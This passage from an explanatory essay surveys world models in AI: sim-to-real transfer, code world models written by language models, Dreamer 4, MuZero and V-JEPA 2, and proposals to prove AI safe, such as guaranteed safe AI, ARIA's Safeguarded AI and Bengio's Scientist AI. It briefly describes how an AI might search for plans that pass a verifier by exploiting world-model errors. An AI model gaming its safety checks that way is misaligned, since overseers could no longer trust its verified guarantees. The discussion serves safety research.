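These errors cause the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when behaviour developed in a simulator is used in reality. Suppose a robot learns to push a 2-kilogram box in a simulator that sets the friction coefficient at 0.5. The simulated box starts to slide at about 9.8 newtons, so the robot may learn to push with 10. If the real coefficient is 0.6, sliding the box takes about 11.8 newtons, so the robot's push doesn't move it.

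The main remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator's settings at random during training. If *θ* stands for the settings and *J* with subscript *θ* for a policy's value in the simulator with those settings, training looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[J_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

A robot that meets friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 can't rely on a push of 10 newtons. It does better by pushing harder until the box moves, which also works at 0.6. The method requires only a range that contains the true coefficient. It doesn't protect against effects that the simulator leaves out, and very wide ranges can make the policy overcautious.

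OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A standard algorithm chose the turns, and the policy controlled the fingers to carry them out. The training software varied quantities such as the cube's size and friction, and widened their ranges whenever the policy performed well. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular hand and cube as it went along. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20 per cent of attempts on the hardest scrambles.

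The hand learned by trial and error in an imperfect simulation of a very small part of the world. Karnofsky had thought this method would require simulating everything perfectly.

More recent methods also use real recordings to correct the simulator. In 2025 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA introduced ASAP, which teaches athletic movements to humanoid robots. They trained a policy in simulation to imitate human movements, ran it on a real robot, and recorded how its motion differed from the simulation. They then trained a second network to adjust the motor commands so that the simulator matched the recordings, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The robot then followed the target movements more closely. Collecting the recordings overheated motors and damaged two robots, and in the real-world tests the researchers learned corrections only for the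 ankles.

### World models written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to write a world model as a program. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program for a game typically contains functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, identify the next player, and return the payoffs and what each player can see. A standard planner can use the program immediately if its rules are correct.

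Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that model ten games, four of which they had invented. For each game, Gemini received the rules in English and records of five matches played with random moves. The researchers' software turned each recorded move into tests of whether the program ran without errors and gave the same next state, legal moves and rewards as the record. When a test failed, Gemini received the error report and wrote a new version. The software kept the older versions and, when choosing which to repair next, favoured those that passed many tests or had rarely been chosen before. The process stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to Gemini.

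The researchers then checked the programs on 10,000 new moves. They also matched each one against an opponent that used the same kind of planner with the game's true rules. Generalised chess and Hand of war are two of the invented games, and the results average over playing first and second:

| Game | Calls to Gemini | Accuracy on new moves | Won / lost against the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 2 | 100% | 48.5% / 51.5% |
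| Generalised chess | 5 | 100% | 33.5% / 30% |
| Backgammon | 17 | 99.93% | 7.5% / 92.5% |
| Hand of war | 144 | 98% | 25.5% / 66.5% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 75–79% | forfeited 94% |

In connect four and generalised chess, a planner using the written model played about as well as one using the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, but their backgammon results contradict this. They don't explain why the planner using the written model lost heavily at backgammon when the model was right on 99.93 per cent of moves. The method failed on gin rummy, which has elaborate scoring.

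They also report that planning with the programs matched or beat having Gemini 2.5 Pro choose moves directly in nine of the ten games. Much of that advantage came from knowing the legal moves. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of the 200 games of generalised chess by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one. Connect four is better evidence of stronger play, because the planner won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit.

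An agent can lose because its world model lacks a single rule, even if the model passes every test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small war game that uses a tiebreak on material when play reaches a set length. The tiebreak decides 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A model without the tiebreak could score 100 per cent on random games, and it was right about more than 98 per cent of the states the planner visited. But an agent using an equivalent model won 40.4 per cent of its 4,800 games, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5 per cent in a fair match.

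If random play triggers a rule with probability *r* per game, then *N* random games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of not knowing the rule to get the expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{cost in play} \times (1-r)^N$$

Five test games have an 88 per cent chance of missing the tiebreak rule, and a hundred have an 8 per cent chance. But if a rule comes up only once in a thousand games, a hundred test games still have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and competent players may seek out the situations where it applies.

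The language models, GPT-5.4 and smaller related models, correctly programmed the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one, even with more examples, including some chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules, not discovering them. Newer models might do better, but in these experiments someone still had to supply the missing rule.

Changing the test was more effective. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon, in which players can't see the whole state. He also built a model that inferred the hidden part incorrectly. The model passed all 8,156 checks from random play but then lost every game. When one game by a competent planner replaced one of the 2,000 random games, the model made four mistakes and failed the test. But that planner already had the true rules, so this check is much harder to copy outside games.

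### Fixed vocabularies and realistic tests

The builders of the successful models knew in advance what to represent, such as the squares of a chessboard, the junctions on a road map or the joints of a robot. Cyc's editors had to include whatever any future question might need, so they faced the philosophers' problem of relevance throughout the project. They could check whether an assertion was true, but they couldn't tell which missing assertion would matter next.

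Gin rummy and the missing tiebreak show that a fixed vocabulary isn't enough. The builders also need tests that cover the situations a planner will bring about. This is easy for a board game, since a computer can play many games under the true rules. Testing a robot can break hardware, and nobody can rerun an economy to see what a different policy would have done. Proposals to prove an AI safe relative to a formal world model face the same difficulty, because nobody can tell from the proof what the model leaves out.

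These histories support the claim that reality is hard to put into a form a computer can use, at least when people must do it by hand and can't limit the subject beforehand. They provide very little evidence about human wants, because nearly every successful case had a simple objective, such as winning the game, arriving early or turning the cube.

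## Proposals to prove an AI safe relative to a world model

Besides planning, engineers could use a world model that people can read and check to prove, before an AI acts, that nothing the AI does will cause a certain kind of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such proposals *guaranteed safe AI*. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

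Proponents want proofs because tests can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. One paper compares this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Besides the AI, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *safety specification* defines, in terms of the model, which effects of the AI's outputs are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish enough about its outputs.

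### A proof about a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the drain of a 100-litre tank that starts half full. Once a minute, it reads the level and decides whether to open the drain for the next minute. According to the world model, at most 5 litres enter the tank each minute, and an open drain removes 15 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

The verifier first shows that the AI always opens the drain when the tank holds 90 litres or more. From any level below 90, the water can rise by at most 5 litres, so it stays below 95, and from any level between 90 and 95 it falls by at least 10. This proves, as no amount of testing could, that the tank never reaches 95 litres, whatever the pattern of inflow and however long the system runs.

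If a storm brings in 12 litres in one minute when the tank holds 89 litres, the AI leaves the drain shut and the tank overflows. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the model's limit of 5 litres was wrong.

The designers can allow for storms by raising the model's limit on inflow to 12 litres and having the AI open the drain at 88 litres. The proof then works again, though the tank can store less water. If they raise the limit to 20 litres to be very safe, the open drain can't keep up and no controller can be proved safe. A more cautious model is easier to trust, but it rules out more systems that would have been safe in practice.

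### From no model to a model derived from physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
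| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

A proof that a program sorts any list correctly comes close to level 5, because it doesn't depend on the weather or on what people do. The paper places hand-written models at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because somebody could write the tank model by hand even though its 5-litre limit doesn't follow from physics. Language models could write readable models at level 2 or 3, and according to the paper, the main difficulty would probably be accuracy. At level 1, writing a specification would first require ontology identification, because nobody knows what the simulator's variables stand for.

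The paper also ranks specifications and verifiers on similar scales. The highest level of specification encodes everything people might want in every context. Most specifications would be far more modest. An AI can satisfy these completely, unlike an ordinary objective, and then gains nothing by pushing further. This reduces the pressure to exploit errors in the world model but doesn't eliminate it. If an AI proposes thousands of plans until one passes the verifier, that plan may pass because the model is wrong about it.

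### Allowing for a wrong model

One way to handle uncertainty is to use several models and give each a probability based on the evidence. If the engineers give a probability of 99 per cent to a model without storms and 1 per cent to one in which the tank is sure to overflow, the estimated risk is 1 per cent. Exact calculations usually take too much computation, but neural networks can learn to approximate them. A stricter method requires the AI to be safe under every model in a set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which the model could leave open within certain limits. Neither method helps if the true explanation, such as a burst pipe, is missing from all the models.

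The paper also gives a simple allowance for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. Over a year, the guarantee is only 59 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 52 million. The proof doesn't give *ε*, so engineers have to estimate it from records and judgement, and the most dangerous errors may concern events they have never recorded.

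### Whether the model can be accurate enough

Nobody has an accurate model of a person, a living body or an economy, and perhaps nobody could write one, or check one written by a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, in that they doubt a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They also say such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. But they don't think these problems defeat the proposal.

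Proponents answer that a proof can account for uncertainty about the model, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee. That is true, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use.

Proponents also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict their effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because such an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a network in a form that nobody can audit.

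Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is partly right. A drug trial assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it doesn't need a model of how the drug works. So people can sometimes get good evidence of safety where they can't write a model. The reply is much stronger for catastrophic risks, because people can't run trials of a catastrophe.

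The most practical reply is that the model can be incomplete. It has to predict only the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI may produce, and even those predictions can be imprecise. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier needs almost no model of biology, because it only has to show that the machine checks each order against the list. In another example, the specification rules out any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or toxin, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The list makes the proof much easier, but it doesn't stop somebody from ordering a harmful sequence that isn't on it.

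**A power grid.** This is a favourable case because the physics is well known. In Britain the grid's frequency has to stay near 50 hertz. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency *f* falls at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. With a loss of 1 gigawatt and 200 gigajoules of stored energy, the frequency falls by about 0.125 hertz per second. Suppose an AI controls large batteries and the specification is that the frequency never drops below 49.5. The AI then has about four seconds to replace the lost power. If the verifier shows that it always does so within three, the frequency stays above about 49.6, provided that no failure exceeds 1 gigawatt and the stored energy doesn't fall below 200 gigajoules.

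This model represents people only by their demand for electricity, which it can leave unspecified within measured limits. Engineers can monitor demand and hand control to a simpler backup when it goes outside those limits. However, the AI might change the limits. If it controls millions of car chargers and heat pumps, switching many of them at once could disrupt the grid more than any power station failure on record, so the model has to include that effect too.

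Nora Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that a direct proof may be intractable when a neural network controls the grid. She suggests training another network to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object that guarantees stability and is much easier to check than to find. A classic example is a function that behaves like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If the function always decreases until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there.

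**A chatbot that must never give harmful advice** can produce almost any text, and the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Advice to double a dose may help one patient and kill another. The specification has only one variable, harm, but predicting it requires knowledge of medicine, law and the reader's circumstances. If the world model allows for any behaviour by the reader, only a silent chatbot would pass, because some reader could misuse almost any answer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that this specification would need a very detailed world model and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes.

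The reply therefore works for the grid but not for the chatbot. It would work for a chatbot that could give only a few hundred expert-checked answers, but few people would want to use one.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that tried to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper* that checks those guarantees.

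ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects funded to develop mathematical languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Fifteen were still active in August 2026. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of work on applications and £8.4 million on a second. Nine teams were working on the first phase by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

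ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, before choosing who would receive the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs, dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's 2026 plan shifts the focus away from the gatekeeper because timely international agreement on one had become less likely.

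By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including the code on millions of Android devices.

The earlier application projects have produced models and methods. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In *ARIA SAGEflex*, the power-systems group PSAL Oxford reports a method for coordinating large numbers of devices on the grid and a way for AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency, but it presents neither as a proof of safety. ARIA has not yet reported an AI that controls a physical system under the kind of guarantee it first set out to demonstrate, though the programme runs until the end of 2027.

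ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that physical systems are too hard to model. But the new subject is easier to model, because a programming language has exact rules. Ammann cites a good precedent, an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including software on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Even these proofs depend on a model of the machine that runs the code, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

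### Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed a different design, in which the world model is learned and the safety argument concerns how it was trained. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (2025). The system forms hypotheses about the world and estimates probabilities, but is meant to have no goals of its own. It resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky described in 2012, but adds a training method intended to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

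*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, called the Predictor. Its training data distinguish claims from facts. If a newspaper reported that a bridge was open, the data record that the newspaper said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge was open as part of explaining the report. People can then ask about the bridge or about what a newspaper would say, and the answers can differ. In the guarded diamond example, this would separate what happened in the vault from what a guard would believe.

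Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. If it did, the Predictor might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a forecast of a bank failure that starts a run on the bank.

Any actions come from separate code that people can inspect. Before taking an action *a*, the code asks the Predictor how likely some harm *H* is with the action and without it. It blocks the action if

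$$\log\frac{P(H\mid a)}{1-P(H\mid a)}-\log\frac{P(H\mid \text{no action})}{1-P(H\mid \text{no action})}>\alpha$$

For example, an action that raises the chance of a blackout from 1 to 2 per cent scores 0.70, so a threshold *α* of 0.5 would block it. Giving an answer also counts as an action, so the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Karnofsky's program left unclear whether `prediction_function` does this.

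The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

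The argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are actually small. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would occur only if the Predictor underestimated danger in many answers that fit together. If a hundred answers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of the necessary error, all of them would be wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a network's errors aren't independent. One mistaken concept could affect all hundred answers, and the probability might then be closer to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns of error are rare whatever causes them, and that nothing in training directly favours them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

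The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no storms, the Predictor can honestly report that the water tank is almost certain not to overflow, and that doesn't count as dangerous under the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and controls on the whole system.

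Critics doubt that prediction and goals separate so cleanly. One reader of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objected that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could act like persistent goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* likewise expects the same alignment failures as in agents. For instance, a Predictor that always overrated the risk of one medical treatment would keep blocking it, much as an agent opposed to the treatment would. Unlike the agent, the Predictor would have no reason to resist correction. But somebody would still have to notice the error, and the network may contain knowledge it can't express in words. Bengio accepts in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the design doesn't fully solve this problem.

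There is little experimental evidence yet. In November 2026, LawZero listed three research papers, only one of which reported an experiment. That experiment tested whether existing language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, and the models' accuracy was often perfect. The result may help show whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AI systems' actions and blocks the most dangerous ones.

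## Experiments in which agents learn a world model and act on it

If people have to audit an AI, they need to be able to read its world model. But an agent that only has to act well can learn its model from recordings, even if nobody knows what the model's variables mean. Experimenters can then test the agent by giving it tasks and counting how often it succeeds.

### Practising inside a learned game

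In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models*, a paper that popularised the term, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. One of their tests used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. A very small policy then practised entirely on these predictions. In the real game it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, and 750 counted as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber had to make the predictions more random than the game, because otherwise the policy learned tricks that worked only in the model.

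In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap followed the same plan in Minecraft, a much larger game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making a series of better tools and digging. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier agents had found diamonds only after practising in the game. Dreamer 3 practised for 1,400 hours with simplified controls for crafting, and OpenAI's VPT for 194,000 hours. Dreamer 4 trained without playing the game, using 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players that included their actions and notes of events in the game.

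Training begins with a network that compresses the video. Hafner and colleagues hide a random share of each picture, up to 90 per cent, and train the network to reconstruct the whole picture from a compact code. Hiding parts of each picture made the later predictions more consistent across the scene.

A second network then learns to predict the code of the next frame from earlier codes and actions. It does this by removing noise. In training, the software mixes the true code *z*₁ with random noise *z*₀,

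$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\, z_1$$

where *τ* is the share of the true code that remains, and the network has to recover *z*₁. To predict a new frame, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up in four steps. Models of this type usually need 64 or more, but Dreamer 4 also learns to take one large step that gives the same result as two smaller ones.

Next, Hafner and colleagues add outputs for the agent's action, the reward and the expected future reward. The agent learns to imitate the human players and to recognise when it has completed any of 20 tasks. The part that predicts the next frame gets no information about the current task. With that information, it might learn that players who are looking for iron tend to find it, and then predict iron whatever the agent does. The researchers also train the predictions on a random sample of play, because a sample chosen for its successes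 would make the predictions too optimistic.

The agent then starts practising in the world model, beginning from a moment in the recordings. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next code, and these two steps repeat. The reward output scores this rollout, and another output estimates the reward still to come after it ends. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a better result than predicted, and less likely if the result is worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned from the human players.

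### Seven diamonds in a thousand games

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour games of Minecraft, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and obtained a diamond in seven games (0.7 per cent). No earlier agent had obtained a diamond without playing the game during training. An iron pickaxe is the last tool a player needs to mine diamonds, but Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only about one in forty of the games where it had made that pickaxe.

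The other agents that learned without playing did worse. A version of VPT that imitated players in 270,000 hours of web video obtained sticks in 53 per cent of games and rarely got further. Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games after further training to imitate the same paid players.

An agent that started from the same world model but only imitated people, without the practice, reached each milestone less often and more slowly, and the difference was largest for the hardest items. Imitation worked even less well when the agent started from scratch or from Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues infer that learning to predict video also teaches a network things that help it choose actions.

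They also built up the predicting network one change at a time, training each version for 48 hours. The last column of the table measures how far the generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better:

| Version | Frames per second | Difference from real video |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| Only 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Plus training for large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
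| Plus predicting and scoring clean codes, with less weight on very noisy ones | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete network | 21.4 | 57 |

Speed matters because the policy learns from a very large number of predicted frames. On a single graphics processor, the complete network keeps up with the game, which runs at 20 frames per second.

In a more direct test of Dreamer 4's model, a person played inside it and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed five in Oasis, the best earlier model of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. However, Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into others.

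Video is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of which buttons somebody pressed, so a world model is easier to train if it needs few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On two standard measures of picture accuracy, it gained 85 and 100 per cent of the benefit of having every action. When they gave it actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it still gained 76 and 80 per cent of the benefit in two other regions, which look quite different and which it had seen only in video without actions.

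Nobody had to write down Minecraft's rules for Dreamer 4, and most of its learning needed only video. The experiment is weaker evidence about long plans. Dreamer 4 discounts future reward by 0.3 per cent per step, so a reward 17 seconds away counts for little more than a third of an immediate one. People also divided the 20-minute job into tasks and gave them to the agent in a fixed order, so it had to learn how to do each task but not which one to do next.

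### Predicting only what the search needs

Dreamer 4's code has to contain enough to redraw the whole picture, including the clouds. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, takes the opposite approach and learns only the predictions that its planner uses. It has three learned functions:

- one turns the board or screen into an internal state;
- one takes an internal state and an action, and returns the next internal state and the reward;
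- one estimates, from an internal state, the total future reward and which actions look promising.

The planner uses these functions to grow a tree of possible futures, mostly exploring the promising branches, and usually plays the action it has explored most. During training, the software runs the model through a few consecutive moves from a recorded game. It then adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards and later results match what happened in the game, and the predicted moves match the moves the search favored. This training does not require the internal state to resemble the next board.

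MuZero matched or slightly exceeded its predecessor, AlphaZero, at chess, shogi and Go, even though AlphaZero had the rules built in. MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari video games. It is the best-known practical case of the value equivalence that Grimm and colleagues studied, in which a model can be wrong about everything that doesn't affect the reward.

Later work showed the drawbacks of modeling so little. MuZero used up to 20 billion frames of Atari play. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor from Tsinghua University, exceeded the median human score after two hours of play per game. One of its main changes was to require that the predicted internal state resemble the one computed from the actual next screen. With so little experience, rewards alone evidently gave the model too little to learn from. In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies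 unlike those it had trained with, which limits how much planning can improve the agent's policy.

Other successors extended the method to games of chance, such as backgammon, and to simulated robots. Results from one of these, TD-MPC2, show how much this kind of model depends on its training objective. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained it without rewards and then had it plan towards goals in four simulated tasks. It failed all 50 attempts at each task. The test was harsh, since its designers had built it to learn from rewards, but a robot meant to do many jobs can't have a reward for each of them in its training data.

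### Searching for a way to a picture

Zhou and colleagues' own system, DINO-WM, learns without any reward. It uses DINOv2, an image network that Meta had already trained, to turn each picture into a grid of descriptions, one for each small patch. A second network learns from recordings to predict the next grid, given recent grids and actions. The user then states the goal as a picture, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

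$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

where *ẑ* with subscript *T* is the predicted description after the last action and *z* with subscript *g* is the description of the goal picture.

The planner searches by the *cross-entropy method*, which is a loop:

1. Draw many candidate sequences of actions at random from a bell curve.
2. Run each one through the world model and score the predicted result.
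3. Keep the best few, and fit a new bell curve to their average and spread.
4. Repeat several times, then return the average.

Suppose a robot's gripper has to move 6 centimetres to the right. The first bell curve is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and six draws from it are −7, −2, 1, 3, 5 and 9. If the model predicts correctly, the best three are 3, 5 and 9. Their average is 5.7 and their standard deviation is 2.5. These values define the next bell curve, so the next draws fall much closer to 6. For a longer plan, the method does this for every action in the sequence at once. The robot usually carries out only the beginning of the plan, looks again and makes a new one, so the model's errors have less time to grow.

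In simulation, DINO-WM pushed a T-shaped block into the required position in 90 per cent of 50 attempts. DreamerV3, trained on the same recordings without rewards, managed 30 per cent. In a simple maze, DINO-WM succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts and DreamerV3 in 100 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the grid of patches with a single summary of the whole picture from the same image network, DINO-WM's success with the block fell to 44 per cent, probably because the summary didn't preserve the exact positions of objects.

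DINO-WM succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts when walls and doors were in new places. With blocks of unfamiliar shapes it succeeded in only 34 per cent, though no other model exceeded 18 per cent. It had trained on four shapes, too few to learn to predict how a new one would slide and turn.

### Robot arms in two laboratories

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on real robots. Its image network learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the 2026 survey *World Models*. In training, the network saw videos with parts missing and predicted descriptions of those parts, not their pixels. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. This second stage needed less than 62 hours of recordings, without rewards or labels for success or failure.

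They tested the system on two arms in two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the recordings. Octo, the system they compared it with, had learned to imitate from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the same set of arm recordings. The table gives successes in 20 trials, ten in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 20 | 20 |
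| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 |
| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 13 | 2 |

V-JEPA 2 clearly did better with the cup, but the samples are small and the tasks are hard to compare. The arm succeeded in 13 trials of picking up and placing the box but in only five of grasping it, even though it can't place a box without grasping it, so details of the set-up must have affected the results.

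The researchers plotted the model's score for different movements towards a goal. The best-scoring movement pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning helps because a robot that carried out a whole plan using these scores would stop short, while one that looks again after each movement can cover the remaining distance.

Assran and colleagues also used Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, as the world model. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos, using 800 predictions, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, using 8,000, so V-JEPA 2 made each prediction about 150 times faster. With Cosmos, the arm reached positions in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Part of V-JEPA 2's advantage may have come from using ten times as many predictions to choose each action.

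The system also needed help from people. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Without these, the system would have had to plan further ahead than it could predict accurately.

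Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, showed that this kind of model can be much smaller. Their system doesn't borrow an image network but learns its own, together with the predictions, by minimising

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next description. The second is LeJEPA's safeguard against giving every picture the same description, and *λ* sets its weight.

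LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In simulation, it beat DINO-WM at pushing a block and moving a two-jointed arm, and did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

It also lost on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the world was too simple for the method. Two numbers are enough to specify a position in the rooms, but training pushes the descriptions to spread evenly over 192 dimensions.

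### Generated worlds as training grounds

Dreamer 4 learned to play one game from recordings of it. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a different world for each request, which a person or an agent can move through. The network predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, without a game engine. Genie 2 could generate a world from a single picture, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a source of unlimited environments for training and testing agents.

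Google announced the latest version, Genie 4, on 27 October, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Three weeks later, it opened Genie 4 to some of its paying subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Popular AI (2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*) notes that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift over time. A castle might have an extra tower when the player comes back to it. This drift could matter a great deal to an agent learning to fetch things, because it would be practising in a world where objects don't reliably stay put.

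The best evidence on training comes from SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent built on the Gemini language model. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the games it trained on and came close to human players. It could also act in worlds generated by Genie 3 and improved there with practice.

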